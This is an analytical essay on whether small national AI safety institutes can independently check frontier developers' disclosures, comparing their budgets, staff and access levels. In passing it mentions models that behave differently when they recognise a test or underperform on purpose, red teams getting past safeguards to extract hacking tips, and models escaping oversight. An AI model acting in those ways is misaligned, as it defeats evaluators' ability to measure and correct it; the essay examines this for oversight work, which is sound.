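# Can smaller national AI safety institutes use developers' disclosures independently?

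## What the institutes are and what a disclosure asks of them

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for its government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and Australia now have institutes too, most of them far smaller than the British one. Much of the information these institutes want is held by frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer chooses what to publish about a model, what to tell a government in confidence, and who may test the model before customers get it (pre-release access). "Disclosure" covers all three. The question for a country with a small institute is whether it can use a disclosure without simply trusting the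 developer or a larger ally.

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all government bodies that employ technical specialists and focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy in general. None of the three has regulatory powers. Their central activity is evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

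Araujo and colleagues see the missing powers as partly an advantage, because a young technical body without them avoids a good deal of bureaucracy and political conflict. But such an institute also can't compel a developer to show it anything. They suggest that being part of government partly makes up for this, since a company that refuses may face tougher rules later. That is plausible for a government that has a huge market or has the developers on its own soil. It is less clear that the same unspoken threat from a small country would influence a developer much.

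### From Bletchley to the Network

The British institute began as a task force. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He remembers hearing that the pace of development surprised even them, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that April, renamed it in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in time for the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November. Governments there signed a declaration on the risks of deliberate misuse and loss of control of "frontier" AI, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of most concern. The institutes still work largely from that list.

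Japan set up its institute in February 2024, inside an existing agency for information technology. Most of the smaller institutes have a similar host body and draw staff from it. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, a group of governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea among those that joined, although none of the five had yet announced much detail about an institute of its own. Some governments gave the job to an existing body. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, and the European Union chose its AI Office, which, unlike the other institutes, also enforces the EU's AI law.

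The group first met formally in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not listed, and Kenya was added.

The names have since changed. The British body became the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, described the change as a reform under the direction of President Trump. In December 2025 the group also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The announcement, UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on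 AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, discusses public trust and adoption at length, whereas the 2024 mission statement focused on understanding risks and minimising harm. The membership did not change. Members run some tests jointly, and in 2026 they finished a first guidance document for evaluators, but each government still interprets the results for itself.

### The UK institute and the US centre as yardsticks

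Britain's AI Security Institute lists on its website more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and access to leading models before release. In October 2026 HM Treasury added £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). No other national institute is known to have comparable resources.

This funding has given the UK institute access that others lack. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the UK institute was the only government body outside the US to test it, and it released findings six days after the announcement. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it's true, access follows competence, and an institute that starts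 with neither has a hard time getting access.

Even the best-placed institute outside the US works mostly from the finished model. The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps both are right, and developers outline their methods but withhold the training data and recipes.

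The US centre is an odder point of comparison. It has changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. The 2026 spending agreement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, allocates "up to $10,000,000" a year, at most about an eighth of the British budget. Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen in 2024.

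Staff have left the US centre since then, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

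The US centre's funding is therefore closer to that of Canada's institute (C$50 million over five years) than to that of the UK's. It counts as a larger partner because the leading developers are mostly American companies, and the centre is their designated point of contact with the US government.

In 2024 Araujo and colleagues expected the institutes to divide the work. The UK and the US would be upstream, designing the tests, and Japan would be downstream, using research and evaluations from abroad. Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development. They thought the EU and Canada might also end up downstream, given their resources, talent and access to developers. They based this forecast on plans and budgets, when most of the institutes had almost no record to judge. They also assumed that the UK and the US would both keep producing work that others could use, an assumption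 that now looks weak for the US.

### What developers disclose and how deep the access goes

The most familiar disclosure is the public report that a developer issues with a new model, often called a "system card". Anyone can read it, but the developer chooses the tests and the level of detail. The developer may also give a government confidential test results. Governments share such results with developers too. The UK institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weak points, gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

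An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, such as a model acting outside the limits its operators set. An outside body can rarely reproduce the event, so it depends on the developer's logs. Access to the model differs in kind from all of these disclosures because it lets the institute produce its own evidence.

In the US, almost all of this disclosure is voluntary. Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details with the US centre, and in September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, as ABC News reports.

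Access comes in levels, and the level fixes what a tester can learn.

| Level of access | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the model answers ordinary customers, and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Interface with safeguards removed | The ability that refusals normally cover up | Why an attempt failed, and whether the model performed below its ability |
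| View of the model's reasoning | Signs that the model recognised a test, or came within one slip of succeeding | Whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer |
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | All of the above, plus the effects of further training, the model's internal activity, and exact reruns months later | The training data and methods |

A developer might provide the access in one of the middle two rows without the other, for example by showing the model's reasoning while leaving the safeguards on. Seeing the reasoning matters more than it used to, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK institute now studies whether models do this.

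The burden of secrecy also grows down the table. A developer can fix a leaked password for a public interface in a minute, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone may download their parameters and run them. Even the smallest institute has the deepest level of access to these models without asking anybody, provided it has the computers. The UK institute's cyber team tests both open and closed models and has measured how far the open ones trail.

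### Five steps, followed through one invented claim

In a made-up example, a developer tells a small institute that its next model gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks. Two weeks before release, the developer sends the institute a confidential report on a trial in which 60 volunteers with no security training tried to break into a practice network. Thirty had the model and 30 had only a search engine. Four people with the model got in, as did three without it.

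The institute first has to receive the report securely, which requires storage the developer trusts and staff with permission to read it. The UK AI Security Institute requires a government security clearance for a job on its cyber team, according to its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, and candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years to get one. Such rules can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. A large institute can work around one missing person, but a small institute's only specialist in network intrusion may not be allowed to read the report.

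The institute then has to understand the disclosure. "Meaningful help" is a claim about uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. There is no settled way to measure uplift, and NIST's draft on evaluating it is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The institute therefore has to ask who the volunteers were, whether a professional attacker would gain more than a novice, and whether the safeguards were switched on.

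An institute also needs someone to check the statistics. The success rates were 13% with the model and 10% without it, but with only 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 13 percentage points worse with the model to 20 points better. The trial is therefore consistent with a model that is useless to attackers, and also with one that doubles a novice's chance of getting in, from 10% to 20%. One competent statistician can work this out without access to the model.

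Reproducing the result costs much more. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% needs about 200 people in each group. It is cheaper to let the model attack a practice network by itself. The UK institute has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human around 20 hours, and in spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. But this test measures what a model does alone, not how much it helps a beginner, so a mismatch with the developer's result would need careful interpretation.

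Repeating anyone's test also requires details of how it was run. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Network's guidance, which covers the settings used to generate the model's outputs, the scoring criteria and the logs. In a companion piece, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods, while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. That is sensible for publication, but a second institute needs the withheld material to repeat a cyber test, so it would again need the secure channel from the first step.

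To challenge the claim, an institute tries to show that it is false, using tests the developer did not choose. If the volunteers used the model with its safeguards on, the trial may show only that the model refuses. The institute would then want a version without refusals, or would try to get past them. The UK red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the small institute managed something similar, the developer could claim only that the model gives no meaningful help to people who soon stop trying to get past its refusals.

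A small institute is better placed to show that a developer's safeguards fail than to confirm that they hold. One successful attack by any team refutes the claim that they hold. If three people with two weeks and a modest computing budget fail to break them, that is only weak evidence for the claim, because a better team might have succeeded.

The last step is to act, and an institute without regulatory powers can press the developer for a fix, warn the people who run hospitals and power grids, advise ministers, or publish. In another of the Network's 2026 papers, the French institute recommends settling before any testing starts which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change that decision.

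The British case shows how directly a national institute's findings can reach the head of government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the prime minister's call for a G-20 agreement alongside the UK institute's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations". This connection can also be lost, as in the US, where the centre's findings no longer reach the public.

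An institute can use a disclosure independently if it can reproduce it, challenge it and act on it without another body's help or consent. To do so, it must first receive and understand the disclosure. An institute that can do only that much may still find serious weaknesses in a claim, as the statistician above did, but it can't replace the developer's evidence with its own.

An institute's independence depends both on whether it needs outside help and on whether it needs anyone's consent. An institute may have the skills it needs but be bound by a confidentiality agreement that lets the developer decide what it may say. Another may be free to speak but unable to run the test. Relying on a login to a developer's model makes an institute less independent, because the company can close the account. Using free public tools does not. For example, Inspect, the testing software that the UK institute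 gives away, will keep working on a Canadian or Korean computer whatever the UK decides later.

By this standard, even the UK institute falls short with closed models, because it tests them only as long as their developers agree. Independence is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the claim as much as on the institute. The same thirty people might complete all five steps for a claim about an open-weight model's safeguards in their own language, but get no further than the second step for the cyberattack trial.

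## Budgets, staff and host bodies, country by country

Japan's institute has about 30 people, and South Korea's government planned for the same number at its own. No official headcount appears to be public for the institutes of Canada, Singapore, France or Australia. Their budgets are a little better documented, but several of the cited figures cover something larger than the institute, such as a research centre or a national AI programme. Much of this confusion arises because a host body usually employs the institute's staff, sets their pay and holds the money, which often makes it hard to separate the institute from its host.

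### Japan

The Japanese institute had roughly 30 staff in December 2025, and the government's draft of its first basic plan for AI called for about twice as many "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with the UK institute. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

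The institute's staff had not doubled by the following spring. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, counts about 30 full-time and part-time staff. A week later, the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, gave 31. That count includes people who also hold a post at the host agency or at RIKEN, a national research laboratory. No later official count seems to be public. The Japan AI Safety Institute's (2026) overview of 1 July has an organisation chart but no headcount.

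The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets a goal of 60 staff for the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and 100 for the year ending in March 2029. The increase that was meant to happen "immediately" will therefore take a year or more, and there is no date for reaching the prime minister's figure of 200 staff.

The government hopes to achieve part of the growth through secondments, in which ministries lend officials for a year or two. Since mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office has been asking ministries to fill a provisional 13 such posts. Five are for safety guidelines in fields such as health care and robotics, data quality and certification. Three are for running the organisation and three for AI security and national security. The last two are for liaison with foreign institutes and a survey of how people use AI. If all 13 officials came and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people.

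The Japan AI Safety Institute has to hire the rest of its staff, mostly researchers. It says recruitment is difficult because AI specialists are scarce everywhere and public-service rules limit what it can pay. The government has told the host agency to rework its salary rules so that the institute can offer higher pay.

The institute's funding has grown much faster than its staff. A supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 provided ¥380 million, and the one for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much. At the Cabinet Office's rate of about ¥200 to the pound, funding rose from £1.9 million to £44 million, which is two-thirds of what the UK institute gets in a year.

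The institute's 31 staff couldn't spend £44 million on their own work alone, and the plan doesn't require them to. The money will pay for tests of what models write in Japanese, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and research on robots that work beside people, which a national laboratory will do under contract. It will also pay for a study of how to test frontier models before release, with the eventual aim of building a dedicated test bed. That study is the closest of these items to what a developer's disclosure would call for, but it is still preparation, because the roadmap has the institute build its test environment before it runs the tests.

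The ¥8.8 billion is also a one-off. *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a briefing from Japan's Cabinet Office in early 2026, says the office transferred the money to the economy ministry on 30 January and the ministry passes it on to the host agency. It also says officials still have to find stable long-term funding. They want the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute so that it can contribute funding every year, which would require a change in the law. In July, the institute's overview still listed only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency as supervisors of its host.

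The ordinary budget offers little further support. *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of AI spending for fiscal 2026, lists a total of ¥1.1 billion for AI governance. About ¥800 million of that is for the education and science ministry's research on making models transparent, and about ¥100 million is for studies under the new AI law, which leaves roughly ¥200 million for everything else. Officials had asked for more, including ¥680 million in the request-stage version, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, for the institute and its partners to work on the security of AI agents. That amount can't have survived in full under the governance heading, although the supplementary budget may have covered it. The summary also leaves out programmes whose AI share officials couldn't separate, so the host agency's regular grant may be paying some salaries that don't show up anywhere.

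That host is the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the July overview also calls the Innovation Platform Agency. The institute's secretariat is part of IPA. In March the secretariat had six teams, including one for technology and one for security. By July it had three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. This looks like a move towards testing, though the chart doesn't show each team's size. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

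Four research bodies work with the secretariat under partnership agreements: AIST (industrial science), NICT (communications technology), NII (informatics) and RIKEN (research across the sciences). They advise the institute and carry out joint studies with it. Twelve ministries and agencies also take part, through a council that the Cabinet Office leads.

On paper, this gives the institute's 31 people a great deal of outside support. In practice, the Cabinet Office found that the national laboratories have the expertise, but the institute doesn't direct them and mostly uses what they produce. NII built a dataset for safer Japanese-language output, which the institute shared with other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built an automated test tool that the institute then published. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the people and resources to develop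 and run tests itself, as its larger counterparts do. The Cabinet Office was arguing for more money at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the institute's weaknesses, but the examples are specific enough to take seriously.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which calls itself a "virtual" organisation, reports that its structure also requires it to follow several bodies' information rules at once, and that its layers of governance make it hard to react quickly. A developer sending it a confidential report two weeks before a release would want to know whose rules covered the file and how many of these bodies could open it.

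### South Korea

The Korean institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which lists it on its website as one of many units, alongside laboratories for AI computing and telecommunications.

Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* describes the South Korean government's plan for an institute with three divisions (policy, evaluation and technology) in Pangyo, south of Seoul. It would start with ten ETRI employees and people on loan from elsewhere, then add about 20 more from 2025. When the institute opened on 27 November 2024, it had eight people, all seconded from ETRI. The Asia Business Daily reported a target of 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. It is unclear whether the institute ever reached 30, because no official count seems to have followed.

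The newspaper attributed the staff shortage to the decision to place the institute under ETRI. It noted that the UK institute already had about 130 people, on salaries reportedly as high as 200 million won (around $135,000), which made it easier to attract good candidates. There is a similar complaint in Japan, where the host's pay rules also limit the institute. But ETRI could supply eight people on the first day, which a new agency doing its own hiring could hardly have done, and 24 Korean companies, universities and laboratories joined a consortium around the institute at its launch.

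In an October 2025 interview, the director, Kim Myung-joo, said that the institute would use "sharply increased funding" in 2026 to expand its testing capacity and deepen partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers (Yoo 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Neither the size of the increase nor the previous budget appears to be public, and if that budget was very small, the new one may still be small. Some of the money may also go to outside partners, in which case the institute's own capacity would grow by less than its budget.

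South Korea set aside 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for AI in 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The budget covers all the country's AI projects, including a national computing centre and a plan to secure 260,000 advanced processors. A tiny fraction of those processors would probably be enough for everything a 30-person testing team could run, but it's not clear that the country's AI safety institute has any claim on them.

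Project money also affects what a small institute tests. At the opening, Kim told reporters that the institute would run deepfake evaluations because the government had already budgeted for deepfake countermeasures for the following year.

### Canada

The Canadian government has explained where a good part of its institute's C$50 million five-year budget goes. The institute sits inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry ministry, according to the department's *Question Period Note* (2025). A dedicated office there handles policy and international relations. Research runs in two streams. In the first, researchers choose the topics, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists across institutions, manages the stream under an agreement with the government. In the second, the government chooses the topics and works with the National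 Research Council, the federal research agency.

The CIFAR stream takes more than half. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, puts the government's contribution to CIFAR at C$27 million. The announcement doesn't state outright that this comes out of the C$50 million, but it presents the institute as the follow-up to that promise, so this is the natural reading. If both sums cover the same five years, the split looks like this:

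- CIFAR research programme: C$27 million, or C$5.4 million a year
- Ministry office and National Research Council projects together: C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year

Assuming each person costs C$200,000 a year, including overheads, C$4.6 million would pay for 23 people and leave nothing for computers. The real team is presumably smaller, since the money also has to cover projects. At the time of the ministry's note, 13 projects were under way with the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. Dividing the whole C$4.6 million evenly among them would give each about C$350,000 a year, enough for fewer than two people.

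The CIFAR money pays for safety research that helps little when a disclosure arrives. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists ten grants from June 2025, on misinformation, trustworthy models and safety in real-world use, and two longer projects from November 2025. One deals with AI-generated material in the courts and the other with models that handle minority dialects badly. A professor with such a grant may well know how to check a developer's claim about cyberattacks. The government can ask for help, but it can't reassign the professor for two weeks, and the professor may not have a security clearance.

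### Singapore

The usual proxy for the Singaporean institute's budget is a S$50 million grant to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that houses the institute. Two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation, granted the money for five years from 1 October 2022. The government made the centre its AI safety institute only in May 2024, about 19 months later, so the funders cannot have set the amount with that role in mind.

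The grant averages S$10 million a year, and safety testing gets only part of it. The centre also funds research at other universities, helps companies try out privacy and security technology, lends them engineers, and trains specialists. There is no published figure for safety testing's share or for the number of people who do the work. The institute therefore gets at most S$10 million a year from this grant, and possibly far less. It could also receive other public money, but none is on record as its own.

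The grant also ends in autumn 2027, after which the institute will need a renewal or a new source of money. In the meantime, it can draw on the researchers of a large university. But a university seems less suited to keeping a developer's secrets, since its researchers come and go and most of them want to publish.

### France

France's institute, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025 as a grouping of four existing public bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for digital science; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government unit with expertise in regulating digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise lead the group. The national investment programme France 2030 supports it, according to LNE's account of the launch (2025).

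INESIA doesn't appear to have a budget or posts of its own. Its four members provide their own staff and laboratories, in some cases substantial ones. One member, LNE, has worked on measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations, including of language, image-processing and robotic systems. France therefore has some capacity, even though its staff column is empty. But most of those evaluations were of ordinary AI products, and it's unclear how many of the people who did them could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

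The French arrangement probably makes it easier to receive a disclosure securely, because a cybersecurity agency and a defence secretariat already handle state secrets. A university centre or a new office in an industry ministry may have to learn how. But nobody can simply order the four French bodies to drop other work, since each has its own director and its own job.

France's national AI spending totals do not show what resources INESIA has. The Cour des comptes, France's state auditor, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state spent about €1.3 billion on the first phase of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and set aside €1.1 billion for the second, from 2023 to 2025. It describes the tracking of the first-phase money as patchy. The second-phase sum was a third less than originally announced, and the state had used only 35% of it by 30 June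 2025.

### Australia and the newcomers

The evidence for Australia is thinner, and the budget figure comes from a wiki rather than an official source. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* gives a budget of A$29.9 million but not the number of years it covers. If it covers the four years over which Australian governments usually plan their spending, the institute has about A$7.5 million a year. The wiki dates the start of work to early 2026, with the institute still recruiting a general manager and a head of research and testing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's overview of its foreign counterparts dates the Australian institute to November 2025. The dates are consistent if the institute was announced in November and started work in early 2026.

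Australia's institute was still looking for its head of testing at the start of 2026, so it can't have had much of a testing team in the first half of that year. Some Australians already want it to be much larger. QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece from May 2026, called for funding of up to A$100 million a year, out of a federal budget of A$735 billion.

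Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute, which is to begin in virtual form. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) treat its scope as unsettled. They discuss pay and flexibility together with the case for making it a GmbH, a limited company. This suggests that the Germans have noticed that public-service salaries made recruitment harder in Japan, or have had the same problem themselves.

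Kenya belongs to the Network, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's overview lists it only as a participant, without an institute. India is not a member, although the Network held its fifth meeting there in February 2026, alongside India's AI summit.

### The institutes side by side

The table converts other currencies at round rates of ¥200, C$1.90, S$1.70 and A$2 to the pound. The yearly amounts are only useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

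| Institute | Host body | Published money | Per year, roughly | Latest published headcount | Latest known change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | IPA, with four partner research bodies | ¥8.8 billion in one supplementary budget | £44 million, once; £1.9 million in the previous one | 31, including people with a second post (April 2026) | Goals of 60 staff by March 2027 and 100 by March 2029 |
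| South Korea | ETRI | None for the institute | Unknown | 8 at the opening in November 2024; about 30 planned | "Sharply increased" funding for 2026, amount not public |
| Canada | Federal industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | £5 million, or £2.4 million without the CIFAR grants | None | Two longer research projects, November 2025 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | S$50 million over five years, for the whole centre | Some part of £6 million | None | Centre's grant ends in autumn 2027 |
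| France | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN jointly | None for the institute | Unknown | None | Launch in January 2025 |
| Australia | Central government | A$29.9 million, from an unofficial source | £4 million, if it covers four years | None | Recruitment of first leaders, early 2026 |

The share of technical staff would be more useful than the headcount, but none of the six seems to publish it. The closest thing to a benchmark is the Cabinet Office's estimate that 90 of the UK institute's roughly 200 staff were specialists. At the same proportion, the Japanese institute would have 14 specialists. The real number could be lower, because a small institute needs nearly as many people as a large one to handle budgets, ministries and foreign visitors.

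### Why the totals mislead

The British budget is about 12 times the Canadian one and at least 11 times the Singaporean one when all three are converted to the same currency and compared per year. The announced figures look closer, but the UK's £66 million covers one year, while Canada's C$50 million and Singapore's S$50 million each cover five.

Using a national AI budget to estimate an institute's funding leads to much larger errors. Japan's AI budget for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion, and the Cabinet Office lists ¥387.3 billion of it, more than three-quarters, for a single project to build AI models for robots and other machines. The governance heading is about 0.2% of the total. Even a governance heading can include much more than the institute. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office put ¥24 billion under AI governance, which covered strengthening the institute, technology against online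 disinformation, and help for South-East Asian countries with their AI rules. The institute's ¥8.8 billion is a little over a third of that.

Even an institute with its own budget may spend it on other people's work. A Cabinet Office funding chart for one Japanese project, which is to produce guides, tools and benchmarks for AI agents, shows the money going from the Cabinet Office to the economy ministry, then to IPA and the institute, and from there to private companies under contract. Contracting is a sensible way to get a tool built quickly when the institute can't hire engineers at public-service pay. But when a developer's new model breaks the tool, the person who understands the tool well enough to fix it may work for the contractor. Canada's research grants raise a similar difficulty, and there the institute doesn't choose the product either.

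Headcounts can overstate an institute's capacity when they include part-time or borrowed staff. If 15 of Japan's 31 people gave half their time to the institute, it would have the equivalent of 23 or 24 full-time staff. Nobody has published the real proportion. An official borrowed for one year might also spend the first few months learning the subject and the last few handing it over, and a developer may hesitate to share secrets with someone who will soon return to another ministry.

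Governments have trouble counting the staff of one another's AI safety institutes. On 31 March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute put the US centre's staff at about 60. A week later, the Cabinet Office put it at about 30, using figures from 2024. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen for that same year. All three figures could have been right at different times, but rankings of institutes by size rely on uncertain figures like these.

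The published figures can also make an institute look weaker than it is. ETRI, LNE and the Japanese laboratories have far more specialists than the institutes attached to them, and some of those people would surely help with an urgent case. How quickly they could help depends on who has the authority to assign them. A director who has to ask four laboratories to lend staff might get a better team than one with ten employees, but perhaps not before the model is released.

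## The case that a small institute can test disclosures itself

The first argument for national testing is that it can be cheap. Training a frontier model takes a company with billions to spend, but putting questions to a finished one costs little. KT, a South Korean telecoms company, wrote 14,135 test items with Korea University and ran them on 12 models, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Assuming 1,000 tokens per item and a price of $20 per million tokens, testing one model would cost about $280, and testing all 12 about $3,400. Even the Canadian institute could afford that every week. Most of the expense is paying people to write the items and check the grading. Tests in which a model works for hours on a simulated network also cost far more per run than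 a single question.

An institute can start this kind of work without asking anyone, because it can open an account for any model on the market and download any open-weight one. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Korean institute had tested 42 models, all after release. It had finished those tests by April, two months before OpenAI and Anthropic signed cooperation agreements with South Korea. Testing after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model from customers, but it can still show that a developer's published claim was wrong.

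The institute also does not have to employ all the testers itself. LNE, the French measurement laboratory, had about 15 people evaluating AI systems in January 2024, a year before France had an institute they could be attached to.

### A French blueprint

That headcount comes from Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), the fullest argument for building testing capacity in one country, which the Paris think tank published that same month. It proposed that the government create an evaluation centre within six months and that parliament later turn it into an independent authority with regulatory powers. The centre would test the most capable general models, coordinate France's part in writing technical standards, and help French AI companies comply with the EU's AI law. It would need 40 to 50 full-time staff for the testing and at least ten more to work with the companies.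 LNE's specialists could form the core, supported by researchers from Inria and two other public research bodies, CNRS and CEA. Charging for evaluations, as LNE already does, might eventually cover part of the cost.

The think tank argued that France had plenty of experience in testing systems that must not fail, such as aircraft, but that this experience was scattered. None of the country's existing schemes covered large general models or had the people and money to do so. The think tank also thought that a government needs evaluation whatever it decides about regulation. Testing lets the authorities step in when a risk looks unacceptable, even if there are no strict rules, and helps any strict rules keep up with the technology.

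The think tank preferred an authority outside the government's direct control. It argued that governments want their countries to lead in AI, so they may play down the risks and cut spending on evaluation if safety starts to slow progress. It pointed to nuclear safety in France, where the technical institute responsible for research and evaluation had a budget of €288 million and the regulator it advised had €68 million. It conceded that the comparison with AI was loose.

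The plan was less self-sufficient than its title suggests, because it relied on developers and partner institutes from the start. It assumed that France could test models before release under an agreement reached at Bletchley, and that other institutes would share privileged information about their evaluations.

France then followed part of the advice. INESIA brought the scattered bodies together, but without the 50 posts. A defence secretariat and an economy ministry directorate lead it, so it is much less independent than the think tank intended.

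### What the institutes want testing for

The institutes' own statements of purpose are more modest and differ a good deal. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants governments to be able to "understand and act on the risks" of advanced AI. In *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the Government of Canada promised projects to assess risks, test systems and write guidance, using the country's existing experts. A senior official told The Logic that Ottawa had not yet decided at the time which risks to test for, or whether to ask for models before their release.

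South Korea is more ambitious. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* describes a programme to define and evaluate risks that need management at national level, such as models that help people make chemical or biological weapons or that escape human oversight. There is also a diplomatic argument for testing. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, describes a proposal for third countries or international bodies to evaluate AI where the United States and China can't inspect each other's systems. South Korea would like to be one of those countries. Both powers would have to hand over their models, though, and China may not regard an American ally as neutral.

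Singapore's AI Safety Institute tests models across languages and cultures to find failures that appear only outside English and to check that safeguards also protect minority groups, according to its *About Us* page.

### What a local tester knows

KT's test items are an example of this local knowledge. Some put risks that exist everywhere into a Korean setting, and the rest cover problems specific to the country, including rental fraud. Many South Korean tenants pay their landlord a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, and swindlers exploit this arrangement. A tester in London who translated an English question set into Korean would probably never think to check whether a model helps write a convincing fake lease of this kind.

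Smaller institutes can also use knowledge of particular industries. The Japanese institute runs working groups on robotics and health care, and researchers at ETRI, which hosts the Korean institute, drew partly on medical device projects to write an international standard for testing AI.

KT's work shows two limits to this argument. KT is a company, so the knowledge belongs to the country and not especially to its institute. KT also says the method can be applied immediately to other cultures, and if so, a large foreign team could use it. The set's other headline subject, Dokdo, raises a further difficulty because South Korea controls these islets and Japan claims them. A model that gives the Korean government's answer might pass a test written in Seoul and fail one written in Tokyo, so it is hard to call either result a measure of safety.

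Local knowledge also matters little for testing some of the claims that governments worry about most. A program that breaks into a hospital's network works the same way in any language. Local knowledge is more useful for testing safeguards, because one request that gets through shows that they fail, and a Korean team is more likely than a British one to find such a request in Korean.

### Guides, standards and research

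The Japanese institute has published more guidance than any of the others. Its two main guides explain what to look for when evaluating an AI system and how to attack one to find its weaknesses. It revised both in March 2025, adding material on images to the first guide and detailed procedures to the second, based on a trial on a prototype system. That September it released the test tool its contractors had built, along with the source code and test data, so that companies could apply the guides without working out their own questions. It has since published a book on handling AI incidents and a manual for companies that appoint a chief AI officer.

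J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute's own account of its year, covers more than 20 activities. None is a test that the institute ran alone on a named developer's model. In-house evaluation is still one of its future aims.
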